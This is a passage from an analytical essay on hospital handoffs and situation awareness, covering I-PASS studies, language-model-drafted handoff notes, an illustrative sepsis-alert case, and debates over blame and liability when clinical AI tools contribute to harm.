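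More importantly, the accounts lead an investigator to look in different places after a failure. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not understand why. One of them put the aircraft into a climb, and it stalled. An investigator who thinks of awareness as something in a person's head may conclude that this pilot lost awareness. The review by Stanton and colleagues traces the loss to the false readings from the frozen tubes and the failed exchanges that followed. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to another critic of the concept, states in its subtitle that systems, not people, lose situation awareness.

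That slogan goes too far, because it doesn't explain why the pilot climbed. The review itself returns to the individual to explain this, suggesting that noise and buffeting led him to believe the aircraft was flying too fast. It concludes that no single account suits every problem. Endsley's account is more useful when a night doctor misreads a chart, but the distributed account is better for a fact that nobody wrote on the chart, because everyone on the night shift may have done their job well.

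### When one part is an AI system

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* says that people working with an AI system need to be aware of the task, the AI, and the teamwork between people and the AI. Her account predicts that a team will make mistakes when people do not know what the AI is doing or how far to rely on it. On a ward, this awareness would mean knowing how the patient is, whether the sepsis software is working from recent results, and who is supposed to respond to its alerts. She recommends displays that show what the AI is doing now and will do next. Explanations of past outputs instead help people learn how the system generally behaves.

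*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses her three levels to describe how AI could weaken ambulance crews' awareness. Paramedics who leave monitoring to software may be worse at noticing subtle changes, because people detect failures more slowly when they watch an automated system than when they do the task themselves. If the software's reasons are hidden, they can't tell when it is wrong about the patient. And if it recommends one step at a time, they may lose their sense of where the patient is heading, which would damage a handoff most because the hospital needs that information. The paper draws these dangers from earlier research. It also reports interviews with 25 US emergency clinicians, whose worries included AI's reliability and its ability to take context into account, but interviews can't show how often such worries come true.

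The distributed account also predicts that a team can go wrong because the AI lacks information that the people have. An article in HindSight (2021), an air traffic safety magazine, urges designers to ask what an advanced technology needs to be aware of and to make sure it can gather that information. For example, a sepsis model that scores a patient every 15 minutes will keep producing the same alert if staff cannot enter a doctor's finding that the fast pulse has another cause.

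Endsley's side has moved towards the same conclusion. The National Academies report suggests that AI teammates may need a model of the task, of the people they work with and of their own limits. By a model of their own limits, the report means only that the software would track its own performance, not that it would be conscious. *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, another of Endsley's papers, predicts that people and AI will need more shared awareness as the AI takes on more of a teammate's work. Kargarnovin and colleagues cite a review that found weaker shared cognition in teams with AI than in all-human teams, so this need is not yet met.

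The two accounts would still predict different results for some wards. If the night staff can answer every question about their patients but the AI is still using yesterday's drug list, tests that question each person would find nothing wrong. On a ward where nobody can recite the drug doses but everyone knows where to find a correct list, the staff might do poorly on those tests, yet the distributed account would predict that the patients are safe. A hospital that wants to know whether its handoffs work has reason to test both the people and the information that passes between them.

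### I-PASS and the standard message

Hospitals have mostly treated handoffs as a problem of lost information. The best-studied remedy is I-PASS, whose letters stand for five things to cover for each patient:

- **Illness severity:** whether the patient is stable, needs watching or is unstable.
- **Patient summary:** why the patient is in hospital, what has happened and the current plan.
- **Action list:** what the next team has to do, and by when.
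- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might happen, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the person taking over restates the main points and asks questions.

The fourth item directly requires projection, Endsley's third level. An outgoing doctor who must finish the sentence "if his blood pressure falls again, then..." has to make a projection and pass it on.

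Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS to trainee doctors in the children's units of nine North American hospitals (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014). The programme also included communication training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the practice going. The researchers compared medical errors before and after its introduction, across 10,740 admissions.

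| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events (harm due to error) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, which would be 14 fewer cases of preventable harm per 1,000 admissions. The handoffs took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

Like the evaluation of COMPOSER, the sepsis system in San Diego, this was a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from other changes at the time. Non-preventable events hardly fell (last row of the table), which is some reassurance, because they probably would have fallen too if the later patients had been less ill or the researchers had looked less hard for harm. But another safety campaign in the same months could have reduced preventable harm alone. Errors fell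 significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and the study can't show why the other three did less well.

In 2023 Starmer and colleagues reported on the programme's wider introduction at 32 hospitals, which included adult medicine. The share of spoken handoffs that covered all five items rose from 20% to 66%, and of written ones from 10% to 74%. Trainees reported 47% fewer harmful events related to handoffs. These results show that hospitals outside the original group can get doctors to use the format. They are weaker evidence about harm than the first study's results, because the trainees who reported the events knew the programme had begun and had been taught to see it as an improvement.

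Neither study separates the effects of the five items from one another or from the effect of the training, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from passing on more facts and how much came from questions by the person taking over.

### The newcomer as a checker

In *Collaborative cross-checking to enhance resilience* (2007), Patterson, Woods and colleagues describe those questions as a safeguard in their own right. They define a cross-check as one person or group examining another's assumptions or actions from a different perspective. A handoff already provides that perspective, because the night doctor did not make the diagnosis, so has no decision to defend, and may have seen a similar case that turned out to be something else.

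The incoming clinician meets three of the four conditions for detecting a mistake fairly well. She has a fresh perspective, she knows what the disease should look like and, at the start of her shift, she may still have attention to spare. She is weaker on the fourth condition, access, because until she sees the patient, she knows about him mainly through the colleague whose mistake she would have to catch.

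The synthesis at the end of I-PASS only partly solves this. Like a pilot's readback of the landing speeds, it catches a misheard message but not a mistake in the original message. A night doctor who restates that the patient has pneumonia shows that she heard the diagnosis. To find out that he has a blood clot in the lung instead, she has to ask why the day team suspected pneumonia and which findings do not fit.

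Ng, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping the baton*, describe why doctors often don't ask. They held seven group discussions with 25 emergency specialists from three hospitals in Singapore. Several thought that working in a team protects against one person's bias, but they also described trusting colleagues' accounts without checking them, especially when busy. Colleagues' omissions misled them as much as errors did, because they took silence to mean there was nothing to report. One said that finding an important fact in the record later, after nobody had mentioned it, "makes you feel very betrayed".

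In one of their cases, a drowsy man who had had a seizure began shouting that he was in pain, then that he was not and just needed to shout. Three senior doctors ignored him for an hour because one of them had seen him earlier and thought he looked all right. He turned out to have a broken neck. All three could hear him, but the other two relied on the first doctor's judgment instead of forming their own.

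Ng and colleagues also found that doctors want to hand over "nicely". They try to finish as many cases as they can before the shift ends and to present the rest with a clear diagnosis and a firm plan. They do this partly out of kindness to a busy colleague and partly for fear of looking slow or indecisive, because the colleague may show surprise that a patient has been there for hours without a decision. To make the case seem consistent, doctors may leave out details that don't fit, or turn a mild discomfort that the patient hesitated to call pain into "chest pain". The next doctor then starts from the wrong diagnosis and may hold on to it even when new results point elsewhere. A tidy handoff therefore increases error overlap between the day team and the night team, in the sense used for pairs of mammogram readers.

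Rank makes it harder to question a plan. The specialists said that juniors in their hospitals rarely challenge a senior's plan because they fear exposing their ignorance or giving offence. Some specialists try to counter this by admitting what they don't know and asking for the junior's opinion, since the junior has often spent more time with the patient. Deference also affects senior doctors who consult other departments. In another case, an emergency doctor repeatedly said that a patient with a weak limb and neck pain was a strange case of stroke, but the neurologist still recommended a clot-dissolving drug. Days later, doctors found that the patient had been bleeding around the spinal cord and that the drug had made the bleeding worse.

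These accounts are doctors' recollections, and people remember dramatic failures more readily than a question that corrected a mistake. Ng and colleagues interviewed only emergency specialists, so the juniors and the neurologist might tell the stories differently. They report no error rate and do not compare types of handoff, but they do explain how a newcomer who is fully qualified to catch a mistake can end up repeating it.

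### Short messages and awkward questions

In a handoff, time spent on a standard message leaves less time for a searching conversation. Handing off 20 patients at two and a half minutes each takes 50 minutes. One extra minute of questions per patient would add 20 minutes, when one doctor wants to go home and the other has patients waiting.

The standard message also helps when people are tired or frightened. Hou and colleagues cite a simulation of a cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. Someone relying on memory in those conditions would leave things out, so it would be a mistake to give up a fixed list for free conversation.

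But the same list can encourage the neatness that Ng and colleagues worry about. A doctor filling in the patient summary may write only a diagnosis, because that is the shortest summary available. Ng and colleagues describe another simulation, in which most teams relied on whichever member had first received the patient's chart to report its contents. If that person didn't mention a detail, the others assumed it wasn't in the chart. A doctor who receives a handoff that looks complete can likewise assume that there was nothing else to report.

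One way to keep both is to leave the format alone and add the question, "What about this patient doesn't fit?" For most patients the answer will be "nothing" and will take two seconds. That leaves the extra minutes for the three or four patients the day team is unsure about. Ng and colleagues suggest slowing down, and sometimes leaving a new patient for the incoming team to assess from the beginning, even though this seems unhelpful. They acknowledge that they have no tested remedy.

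### Handoff notes drafted by language models

A language model can draft the written part of a handoff from the patient's record in seconds. In an early test, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman and colleagues (2024) used the records of 1,600 emergency patients admitted to a New York hospital. They compared the model's notes for the handoff from the emergency department to the ward with the notes doctors had written.

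The result depended on who, or what, did the marking. On automated measures that compare the wording of a summary with its source, the software did better than the doctors. When physicians reviewed a sample of 50 cases, they gave the doctors' notes the higher marks:

| Physicians' ratings, out of 5 | AI-written notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

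The automated measures score a note higher for staying close to the record. But a good handoff note sometimes has to depart from it, for example by saying that the recorded diagnosis is doubtful. Physicians can give credit for that when they judge a note. Newer models probably write better notes than the old ones in this test, but a hospital that judged them by matching words alone would still give no credit for justified departures from the record.

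Williams and colleagues (2025) tested a related task in *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. For 100 hospital stays, 22 physicians reviewed an AI's account of the stay and a doctor's, without knowing who had written each. They rated the overall quality about the same. The AI's accounts were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, and they contained an average of 2.9 errors each, compared with 1.8 in the doctors' accounts. The reviewers judged the potential for harm to be low in both.

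A concise, coherent account that leaves things out is close to what the doctors in Singapore meant by a "nice" handover. Software doesn't leave things out to impress colleagues, but the night doctor faces the same difficulty. If a colleague wrote the note himself, she can question him and may hear hesitation in his answer. If he only skimmed a draft that software wrote for him, he may not know what it left out, because omissions are the hardest errors for him to spot, as with notes from AI scribes.

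The reviewers in both studies had time to compare each note with the record. Neither study observed doctors using the notes or measured whether the notes helped them understand their patients better or catch more of the previous team's mistakes. To find out, researchers could plant a wrong diagnosis in a set of simulated cases, give some doctors an AI-written note and others a doctor's note, and count how many in each group noticed the error. Some doctors in each group should also be able to question the outgoing doctor, because a slightly worse note may do no harm if it leads to a good conversation.

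### An alert at noon and a doctor at night

In a constructed case, a woman of 58 is in hospital with a severe asthma attack. Her treatment includes steroids and regular doses of salbutamol, which opens the airways and also speeds up the heart. At noon her pulse is 124 and her white blood cell count is high, and the hospital's software raises a sepsis alert. The day doctor examines her and finds that she has no fever and is breathing more easily. Salbutamol explains the pulse and steroids explain the blood count, so he overrides the alert, choosing "not clinically relevant" from a menu. He tells the bedside nurse that the pulse should settle once the salbutamol wears off, and that if it doesn't they should look for an infection.

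The last dose is at 3 p.m. The shift changes at 8 p.m., and the nurse goes home. A language model has drafted the handoff note from the record. The note describes an asthma attack that is improving on treatment and mentions a noon sepsis alert that a doctor reviewed and overrode. Every statement in the note is true. The day doctor reads it, finds nothing wrong and signs it.

At eleven that night the woman's pulse is 122, and the software raises another alert. The night doctor sees that a colleague dismissed the same alert at noon, when the pulse was much the same, so she dismisses it too. The noon override was correct because salbutamol explained the fast pulse, but the drug should have worn off hours ago. The fast pulse now needs another explanation, such as pneumonia.

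The missing reason could also cause the opposite mistake. If the woman were still receiving salbutamol every few hours, the override would be as sound at eleven as it was at noon. A night doctor who didn't know why her colleague had overridden the alert might, as a precaution, start antibiotics and a large volume of fluid that the patient didn't need. To decide whether to rely on the override or treat the patient, she needs to know the reason for it and when that reason stops applying.

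On Endsley's account, the night doctor has only the first of the three levels of awareness. She knows the pulse and the history of alerts, but not what the pulse meant at noon or how it was expected to change by evening. The distributed account identifies an earlier failure. For eight hours the reason was in the system, because the day doctor and the nurse knew it, but it was never entered in the record. The sepsis software therefore could not take it into account at eleven, and even a better language model could not have included it in a summary.

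With I-PASS, the day doctor would have had a place to give his reason for overriding the alert. Under contingency planning, he could have said that if her pulse was still above 100 by nine, the salbutamol was no longer the cause and the night doctor should look for infection. He might still have forgotten to say so, because he had already read and approved a note with no obvious gap in it. If the night doctor had asked for the reason, the day doctor would have given it in one sentence.

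### Do reasons and doubts get passed on?

There is little direct evidence on how often the reason for an override is passed on at a handoff. Hartman, Williams and their colleagues did not test this in their studies of AI-written notes. Some hospitals would struggle to find out, since their software may record that a clinician closed an alert but not why.

Doctors do not always convey their own doubts at handoff. Ng and colleagues cite a study by Horwitz and others in which emergency staff played down their uncertainty to show that a patient needed admission. In another, by Power and others, hospital specialists acknowledged presenting cases in whatever way was most likely to get a patient into intensive care. If people leave their own uncertainty out of a handoff, they may well leave out the uncertainty in the software's output too. They could report a sepsis score just above the threshold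 as "flagged for sepsis", and might not mention a score just below it.

The National Academies list how AI systems communicate their confidence among the subjects that still need research. Showing a percentage on the screen would be a start, but it helps the night team only if the handoff includes it. The percentage also needs a timestamp, because a score from noon may be out of date by evening.

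A hospital could measure how many override reasons are lost with a small audit. In an invented example, it takes 100 overridden alerts and interviews each doctor the same day. If doctors had a good reason for 90 of the overrides, but only 40 of those reasons are in the record and 20 appear in the next handoff note, then 50 were lost before the language model could include them and 20 were lost afterwards. To reduce the first loss, the hospital needs a different override screen, with room for a short reason and a time to look again. It can address the second by instructing the language model to carry over every override with its reason, and to write "reason not recorded" where there is none, so that the night doctor at least knows what to ask before her colleague leaves.

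## Who ought to answer when no one person made the decision

Suppose the woman with asthma dies of pneumonia because the night doctor dismissed the second sepsis alert. The day doctor never recorded why he had overridden the first one, and somebody at the hospital had chosen an override screen with no space to enter a reason. Distributed cognition can help an inquiry trace how these actions produced the decision, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, did wrong.

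People can be to blame for a decision even when a whole system made it. When one robber drives, another opens the safe and a third keeps watch, a system carries out the robbery too, and all three are guilty. But not everyone who contributed is to blame. The factory that made the salbutamol contributed to the woman's fast pulse at noon, and it did nothing wrong. Deciding who is to blame takes a moral principle as well as a causal account. The moral verdict may also differ from the legal one.

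### Blame and the chance to notice

Seifert and Hutchins's four conditions for detecting an error suggest one such principle. It is fair to blame someone for missing a mistake only if they had access to it, an expectation to compare it with, attention to spare and a perspective that could reveal it. Seifert and Hutchins used the conditions only to describe how navigators catch errors. Applying them to blame also requires the familiar premise that people are not to blame for failing to do what they could not do.

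Sometimes people fail to meet one of the conditions through their own fault. A doctor who never opened the record can't excuse herself by saying she had no access to it. The principle therefore has to cover the conditions people could reasonably have met as well as those they did meet. In other cases, someone else prevented them from meeting the condition, and that person may bear part of the responsibility.

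| Condition | How a clinician can lose it | Who could have prevented this |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An alert never appears on her screen | The vendor, or the deployer's technical staff |
| Expectation | An update changes which patients the tool gets wrong, and nobody tells her | The vendor and the deployer |
| Attention | She has to read twice as many scans in the same time | The managers who set her workload |
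| Perspective | The screen shows the AI's answer before she has formed her own | Whoever designed the workflow |

People often meet these conditions only in part. In the British mammogram experiment, experienced readers missed most of the cancers that the AI system had left unmarked, though they caught most of those cancers when they worked without the system. If a clinic shows readers the marks first, a reader who misses such a cancer has done what most of her colleagues would have done. If the people who chose that arrangement knew of the effect, they bear more responsibility for the miss than she does.

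Noticing a mistake is also not enough if the person has no power to correct it. The nurse in Nevada, for example, could refuse to give fluids but could not order another treatment. The principle limits only blame, so a doctor who had no chance of catching an error can still owe the family an explanation of what happened.

### The clinician who acts

The traditional view is that the clinician who acts on advice is responsible for the result. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, set out the argument for this view before rejecting it. The clinician in charge collects information from colleagues and computers, weighs it and decides. Spotting bad advice is part of that job, so she is responsible if she acts on it. The view has other points in its favour. The clinician has usually examined the patient, may know things that the software doesn't,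 and can stop the treatment. The patient also knows who she is.

Smith and colleagues reply that the argument assumes the clinician can tell when the advice is bad. She can ask a human colleague for reasons, but many AI systems cannot give reasons she can check. Hospitals also buy these systems to find things that clinicians miss. She is at fault if she follows a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one, but she has no way of knowing which she is doing. A clinician who had to take all of that blame would do best never to use the system, and patients would then lose any benefit it offers.

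The doctor may not be free to refuse the AI system, either. Smith and colleagues imagine a system that Britain's national guidance body has approved, the hospital has paid for, the doctor's insurer expects her to use, and the patient has asked for. The company that built the system was under no comparable pressure to sell it.

This reply is strongest when a clinician can't find the error without understanding the software's reasoning, but often she can. A doctor who sees that a model has recommended a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy can reject it without knowing how the model works. Smith and colleagues accept that clinicians are to blame for reckless decisions and for following a "glaringly dangerous" recommendation. They also concede that their argument would have "less bite" if systems could produce clear explanations of their outputs, though they doubt that complex ones ever will.

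Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that if nobody could assess the basis of a tool's recommendation within a reasonable clinical time, the tool is replacing the clinician's decision, even if the vendor markets it as support. They think it then becomes impossible to say who is responsible for the consequences.

A moderate defender of the traditional view can accept the four conditions and would blame the clinician only for errors she had a fair chance to catch. A stricter defender would hold her responsible anyway, as navies have traditionally held a captain answerable when his ship runs aground, even if he was asleep. That rule makes sense for deciding who must explain the error and put things right, but using it to assign blame would treat a careful doctor and a careless one alike.

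### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied Duke's sepsis nurses with Watkins, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator closest to an accident can take the blame for an automated system over which they had only limited control. This protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

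One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They then cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the public discussion focused on their error. The operators misinterpreted the light much as the UCSF nurse misinterpreted her barcode scanner's confirmation.

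Her other main example is Air France Flight 447. Automation did most of the flying on such aircraft, so pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude. It then handed control to the crew at one of the most difficult moments. Elish objects that blaming the pilots alone leaves out the people who designed the automation and decided how pilots would train, though she doesn't claim the pilots made no mistakes.

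Smith and colleagues apply the term to clinicians who use AI. They quote an unnamed IBM executive consultant as saying that Watson, a system that ranked cancer treatments, "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do". If the doctor makes every decision, the company seems to have no decisions to answer for.

A clinician who gets the blame is in a moral crumple zone only if they had little control. The London staff member who noticed Annie's false diagnoses and then saved them by accident did have a real chance to stop the error.

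### Does blame keep people attentive?

One argument for holding the last person responsible is that it gives her a reason to look for mistakes. Janhonen and colleagues list greater accountability for users among the ways to reduce complacency, along with better working conditions and less mental strain. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found support for this in another experiment with students in a simulated cockpit, where those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Penda's clinicians also resolved more red alerts once managers tracked them, though other changes may explain part of the increase.

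These results concern mistakes that people could have found. The students had other instruments to compare with the automated aid, and Penda's clinicians had the patient in front of them. A duty to check can make people more attentive, but it can't fill in an allergy that is missing from a note or make someone think about a problem differently.

Suppose an AI tool makes ten mistakes in a month. A careful clinician could catch six, and the other four leave no sign she could see. If she now catches three, the prospect of blame might lead her to catch all six. Blaming her for the other four would not help her catch them, and would only give her a reason to avoid the tool or to follow it against her own judgement.

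Blaming only the clinician also affects how careful everyone else is. As Smith and colleagues point out, a company that never answers for its system's errors has no incentive to make the system safer than profitability requires. Holding only the clinician responsible can therefore make her more attentive but the developer less careful. The gain in her attention is a reason to give clinicians a definite duty to check, and to blame them when they neglect checks they could have made, but not to make them answer for everything else.

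### Matthias and the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that some machines cause harm for which we cannot fairly blame anyone. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, control passes from the maker to the user through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

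Matthias argues that learning machines no longer fit this arrangement. In a neural network, the type of software behind most current AI, what the machine has learned is spread over a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. If it keeps learning during use, its behaviour also depends on where it has been used. The programmer can't predict what it will do, and the user can't look it up in a manual. Matthias concludes that neither has enough control to be responsible.

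One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, designed for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who is misdiagnosed may suffer fear and expense. But Matthias does not think we can justly blame the programmer, who chose the less dangerous kind of error, if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. An expert could not check each result either, because nobody would need the program where an expert was available.

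That last step does not hold for many hospital tools. Breast screening programmes use AI to save radiologists' time, and a radiologist could still read any of the images. When a programme decides that no radiologist will read an image, the people who made that decision can answer for it. Many clinical tools also don't learn during use. Epic's sepsis model, for example, changed when the company released a new version, and between versions a hospital can test the model it has.

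The argument also relies on the idea that nobody can foresee the particular error, but people are often responsible for risks without being able to predict the particular harm. A hospital that gives a drug to 10,000 patients may know that about ten will react badly without knowing which ten, and it still has to watch for reactions and be ready to treat them. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't guarantee that a machine will not make an error. That is true, but people can take precautions without a guarantee. He himself accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a machine without properly warning of its dangers.

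A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable precautions and the machine did harm anyway. Medicine had such cases before AI. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society doesn't hold anyone responsible and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. That may be the right answer for some harm by AI, as long as people first check that the precautions were reasonable.

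Matthias would probably accept the four conditions, which are close to his own requirement of control. But examining each condition separately leads to a different conclusion from his. If the clinician had no way to detect an error, somebody may have decided to use the tool where nobody could detect one. Nearly twenty years after his paper, Matthias himself was looking beyond programmers and users, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

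### Tigard's case that there is no gap

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that the problem exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. John Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and a machine isn't the sort of thing one can blame, then nobody is responsible, and there is still no gap because the demand for a culprit was a mistake.

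The second half of this argument settles less than it seems to, because Matthias could agree that nobody is to blame in such a case. That is what he means by a gap. A patient harmed by an AI tool would be no better off for learning that her demand for a culprit was confused. She would still want to know what happened, and somebody would have to prevent it from happening again.

Tigard's more useful contribution is his account of how people hold one another responsible. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he describes how someone hurt by a friend's carelessness gets upset and says so, which may lead the friend to apologise and behave differently. Asking for reasons is an important part of holding someone responsible. In a hospital, a family can ask the doctor what she saw on the screen and the managers why they bought the tool. Both can answer even though neither could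 have predicted the output.

Tigard thinks that such practices are flexible enough for AI, because people can take measures against the designers, programmers or users, or try to improve the technology. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, objects that when a network is opaque, it is hard to match penalties for developers to the harm it caused. Debugging a faulty network afterwards also does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products. Tigard responds to worries about opacity by saying that adult humans also fail to give adequate reasons for what they do. But a hospital can supervise a doctor whose reasons are poor, or stop her from practising, whereas only someone with access to the software can correct it.

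In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant take a position close to Tigard's. They agree that people hold one another responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control, but they think he fails to explain what justifies the practice. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they argue that it is justified because it helps people become more responsible. That view gives us a good reason to accept the four conditions. Blaming a nurse for an error she could not have seen teaches her nothing she can use, whereas blaming a hospital for failing to record which alerts its staff saw may lead it to start recording them.

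Tigard also suggests that it may make sense to hold some machines responsible in some ways. Danaher reports a similar proposal by Christian List, who compares certain AI systems to organisations. This is a minority view in medicine. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of AI ethics in radiology and oncology, says AI has causal influence but no moral agency, and warns that even calling it an "assistant" may weaken professional accountability. The same warning would apply to Yuh and colleagues' term "AI colleague".

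### Many hands

When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to find anyone whose share seems large enough to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. It is nearly the opposite of Matthias's problem, because there are too many candidates for blame instead of none. Hannah Bleher and Matthias Braun describe responsibility for AI-supported clinical decisions as diffused in this sense, meaning that one could plausibly assign it to several people.

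Health workers interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* did not think that responsibility disappeared when AI entered their work. They were unsure whether it would fall on the clinician who accepted the advice, the hospital, the developer, the regulator or the wider system. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, mentions a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

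Smith and colleagues want developers, clinicians and clinical institutions to share responsibility. They include developers by applying two conditions from the bioethicist Fuscaldo, who holds a person responsible for a consequence if she acted freely and the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. Nobody forces a company to sell clinical AI. The company may not foresee which outputs will be wrong, but it can foresee that some will be and that a busy clinician will sometimes accept one. Smith and colleagues call these errors "foreseeably unforeseeable". Warning users to double-check the output only partly discharges the company's responsibility, because the company knows that users are imperfect.

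Smith and colleagues use the example of a real model that nobody put into clinical use. Researchers trained it to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Those patients died less often in the training data, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital used such a model during a busy winter, a doctor might send home an asthmatic patient who needed critical care. Smith and colleagues would hold both the doctor and the developer responsible.

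The four conditions support that verdict and help divide the responsibility, because the doctor and the developer each answer for the checks they were in a position to make. The doctor knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and she has the patient in front of her, so she has a fair chance of noticing the mistake if she has time to think. The developer can't see that patient, but it can compare the model's predictions for thousands of patients with and without asthma and ask doctors whether the pattern makes sense.

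Within a company, it may be impossible to tell which programmer's work led to a harmful output. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest treating the company as a single agent with duties of its own. They also propose that people outside the company, including clinicians who did not help build the system, examine it before hospitals use it.

When responsibility is shared, everyone may assume that somebody else is checking. A vendor may expect the hospital to watch for falling accuracy while the hospital expects the vendor to do it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* offers a partial remedy, adapted from Danaher, which it calls shared responsibilization. The people involved willingly take responsibility for cases where nobody can establish who was right, such as a radiologist's decision to defer to an opaque system. That would spare patients an argument over blame. But people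 also need to agree in advance on specific duties, such as who will test a new version of the system, because a general willingness to answer for errors doesn't assign those duties to anyone.

### Dividing the duties over a tool's life

Eunice Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, proposes a framework for doing this in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), which shares its title with the radiology review. She uses "accountability vacuum" to mean duties that nobody has clearly assigned or that nobody carries out in practice, not an absence of law. She separates legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight so that a hospital can't treat one as covering the rest.

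Agyei examines four cases: IBM's Watson for Oncology, Epic's sepsis model, screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand, and an algorithm that used patients' costs to estimate their health risks and so disadvantaged Black patients. The cost algorithm is an especially good example of why clinicians can't hold all the duties. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. A doctor who saw one patient's score had nothing to compare it with. Researchers found the error only when they compared many patients' scores with their health, which the developer or a large health system could have done earlier.

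The framework follows a tool through its life and identifies who is responsible, how monitoring works, how people investigate incidents, and how patients get information and redress. Agyei presents it as a proposal and does not claim that the law already imposes each duty. Applied to a sepsis model, the six kinds of work that she lists might lead to a division like this one, which is only an illustration:

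| Work | Example of a duty | Who is in a position to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Check whether the model relies on doctors' existing suspicions | Developer |
| Procurement | Ask for results from similar hospitals | The deployer's buyers and senior clinicians |
| Validation | Test the model on local patients and set the threshold | The deployer's data team |
| Deployment | Decide who receives each alert and who may overrule the protocol | Clinical managers |
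| Monitoring | Count missed cases and false alerts every month | A named person at the deployer, with data from the vendor |
| Correction | Repair the model, or switch it off | Vendor for repairs, deployer for switching off |

Clinicians would still have to examine the patient and respond to alerts. Other writers suggest ways to make such a list binding. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* would require a hospital to document who is responsible for each task, including who has the authority to suspend the tool, before starting to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* would add a plan for returning to the previous arrangement, and a record of which version of the tool was running, what it showed and how the clinician interpreted it. Penda lacked part of such a record in the case of the infant who died.

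Formally assigning a duty to someone does not make the division of responsibility fair if that person lacks the means to carry it out. If a hospital names one nurse as the monitor of 15 AI tools and gives her an hour a week, she has four minutes a week for each. She has formally accepted the duty, but the hospital has not given her enough time to do it. If she misses a decline in one tool's performance, the managers who set her hours bear more responsibility than she does. The same applies to a data team that has to monitor a model without access to its past scores.

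Even with a good division of duties, a patient can't be expected to know whether an error began with the vendor, the data team or the doctor. Somebody has to answer her first and work out who was at fault afterwards. The hospital, as deployer, is usually the best candidate, because it chose the tool, employs or engages the staff and can collect records from everyone involved. If the vendor turns out to be mostly at fault, the hospital should pursue that, but the patient should get an explanation and further care without waiting for the result.

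## Who is held liable: courts, contracts and professional rules

A hospital can explain an error to a patient before anyone has settled who was at fault. Compensation usually takes longer because a court has to link the harm to a particular defendant, and a contract signed years earlier may determine who pays. Most of the rules are older than clinical AI. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office in which only four countries, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for AI errors.

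### Negligence and product liability

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and harmed her as a result. For a doctor, the standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. A court therefore considers whether such a doctor would have followed the AI's output in the circumstances. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) points out that the standard may come to include using AI. Once most radiologists use a tool, a radiologist who works without it may have to explain why.

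A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. It can also be liable for its own negligence, for instance if it installs a tool without testing it.

Product liability law is the main way for a patient to sue the developer. She has to show that the product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings, and that the defect harmed her. In many places she does not have to show that the developer was careless. But a wrong output is not necessarily a defect. A sepsis model set to catch 60% of septic patients will miss 40% even when it works as described. A patient it missed would have to argue that a safer design was feasible, or that the developer failed to warn the hospital of the model's limits.

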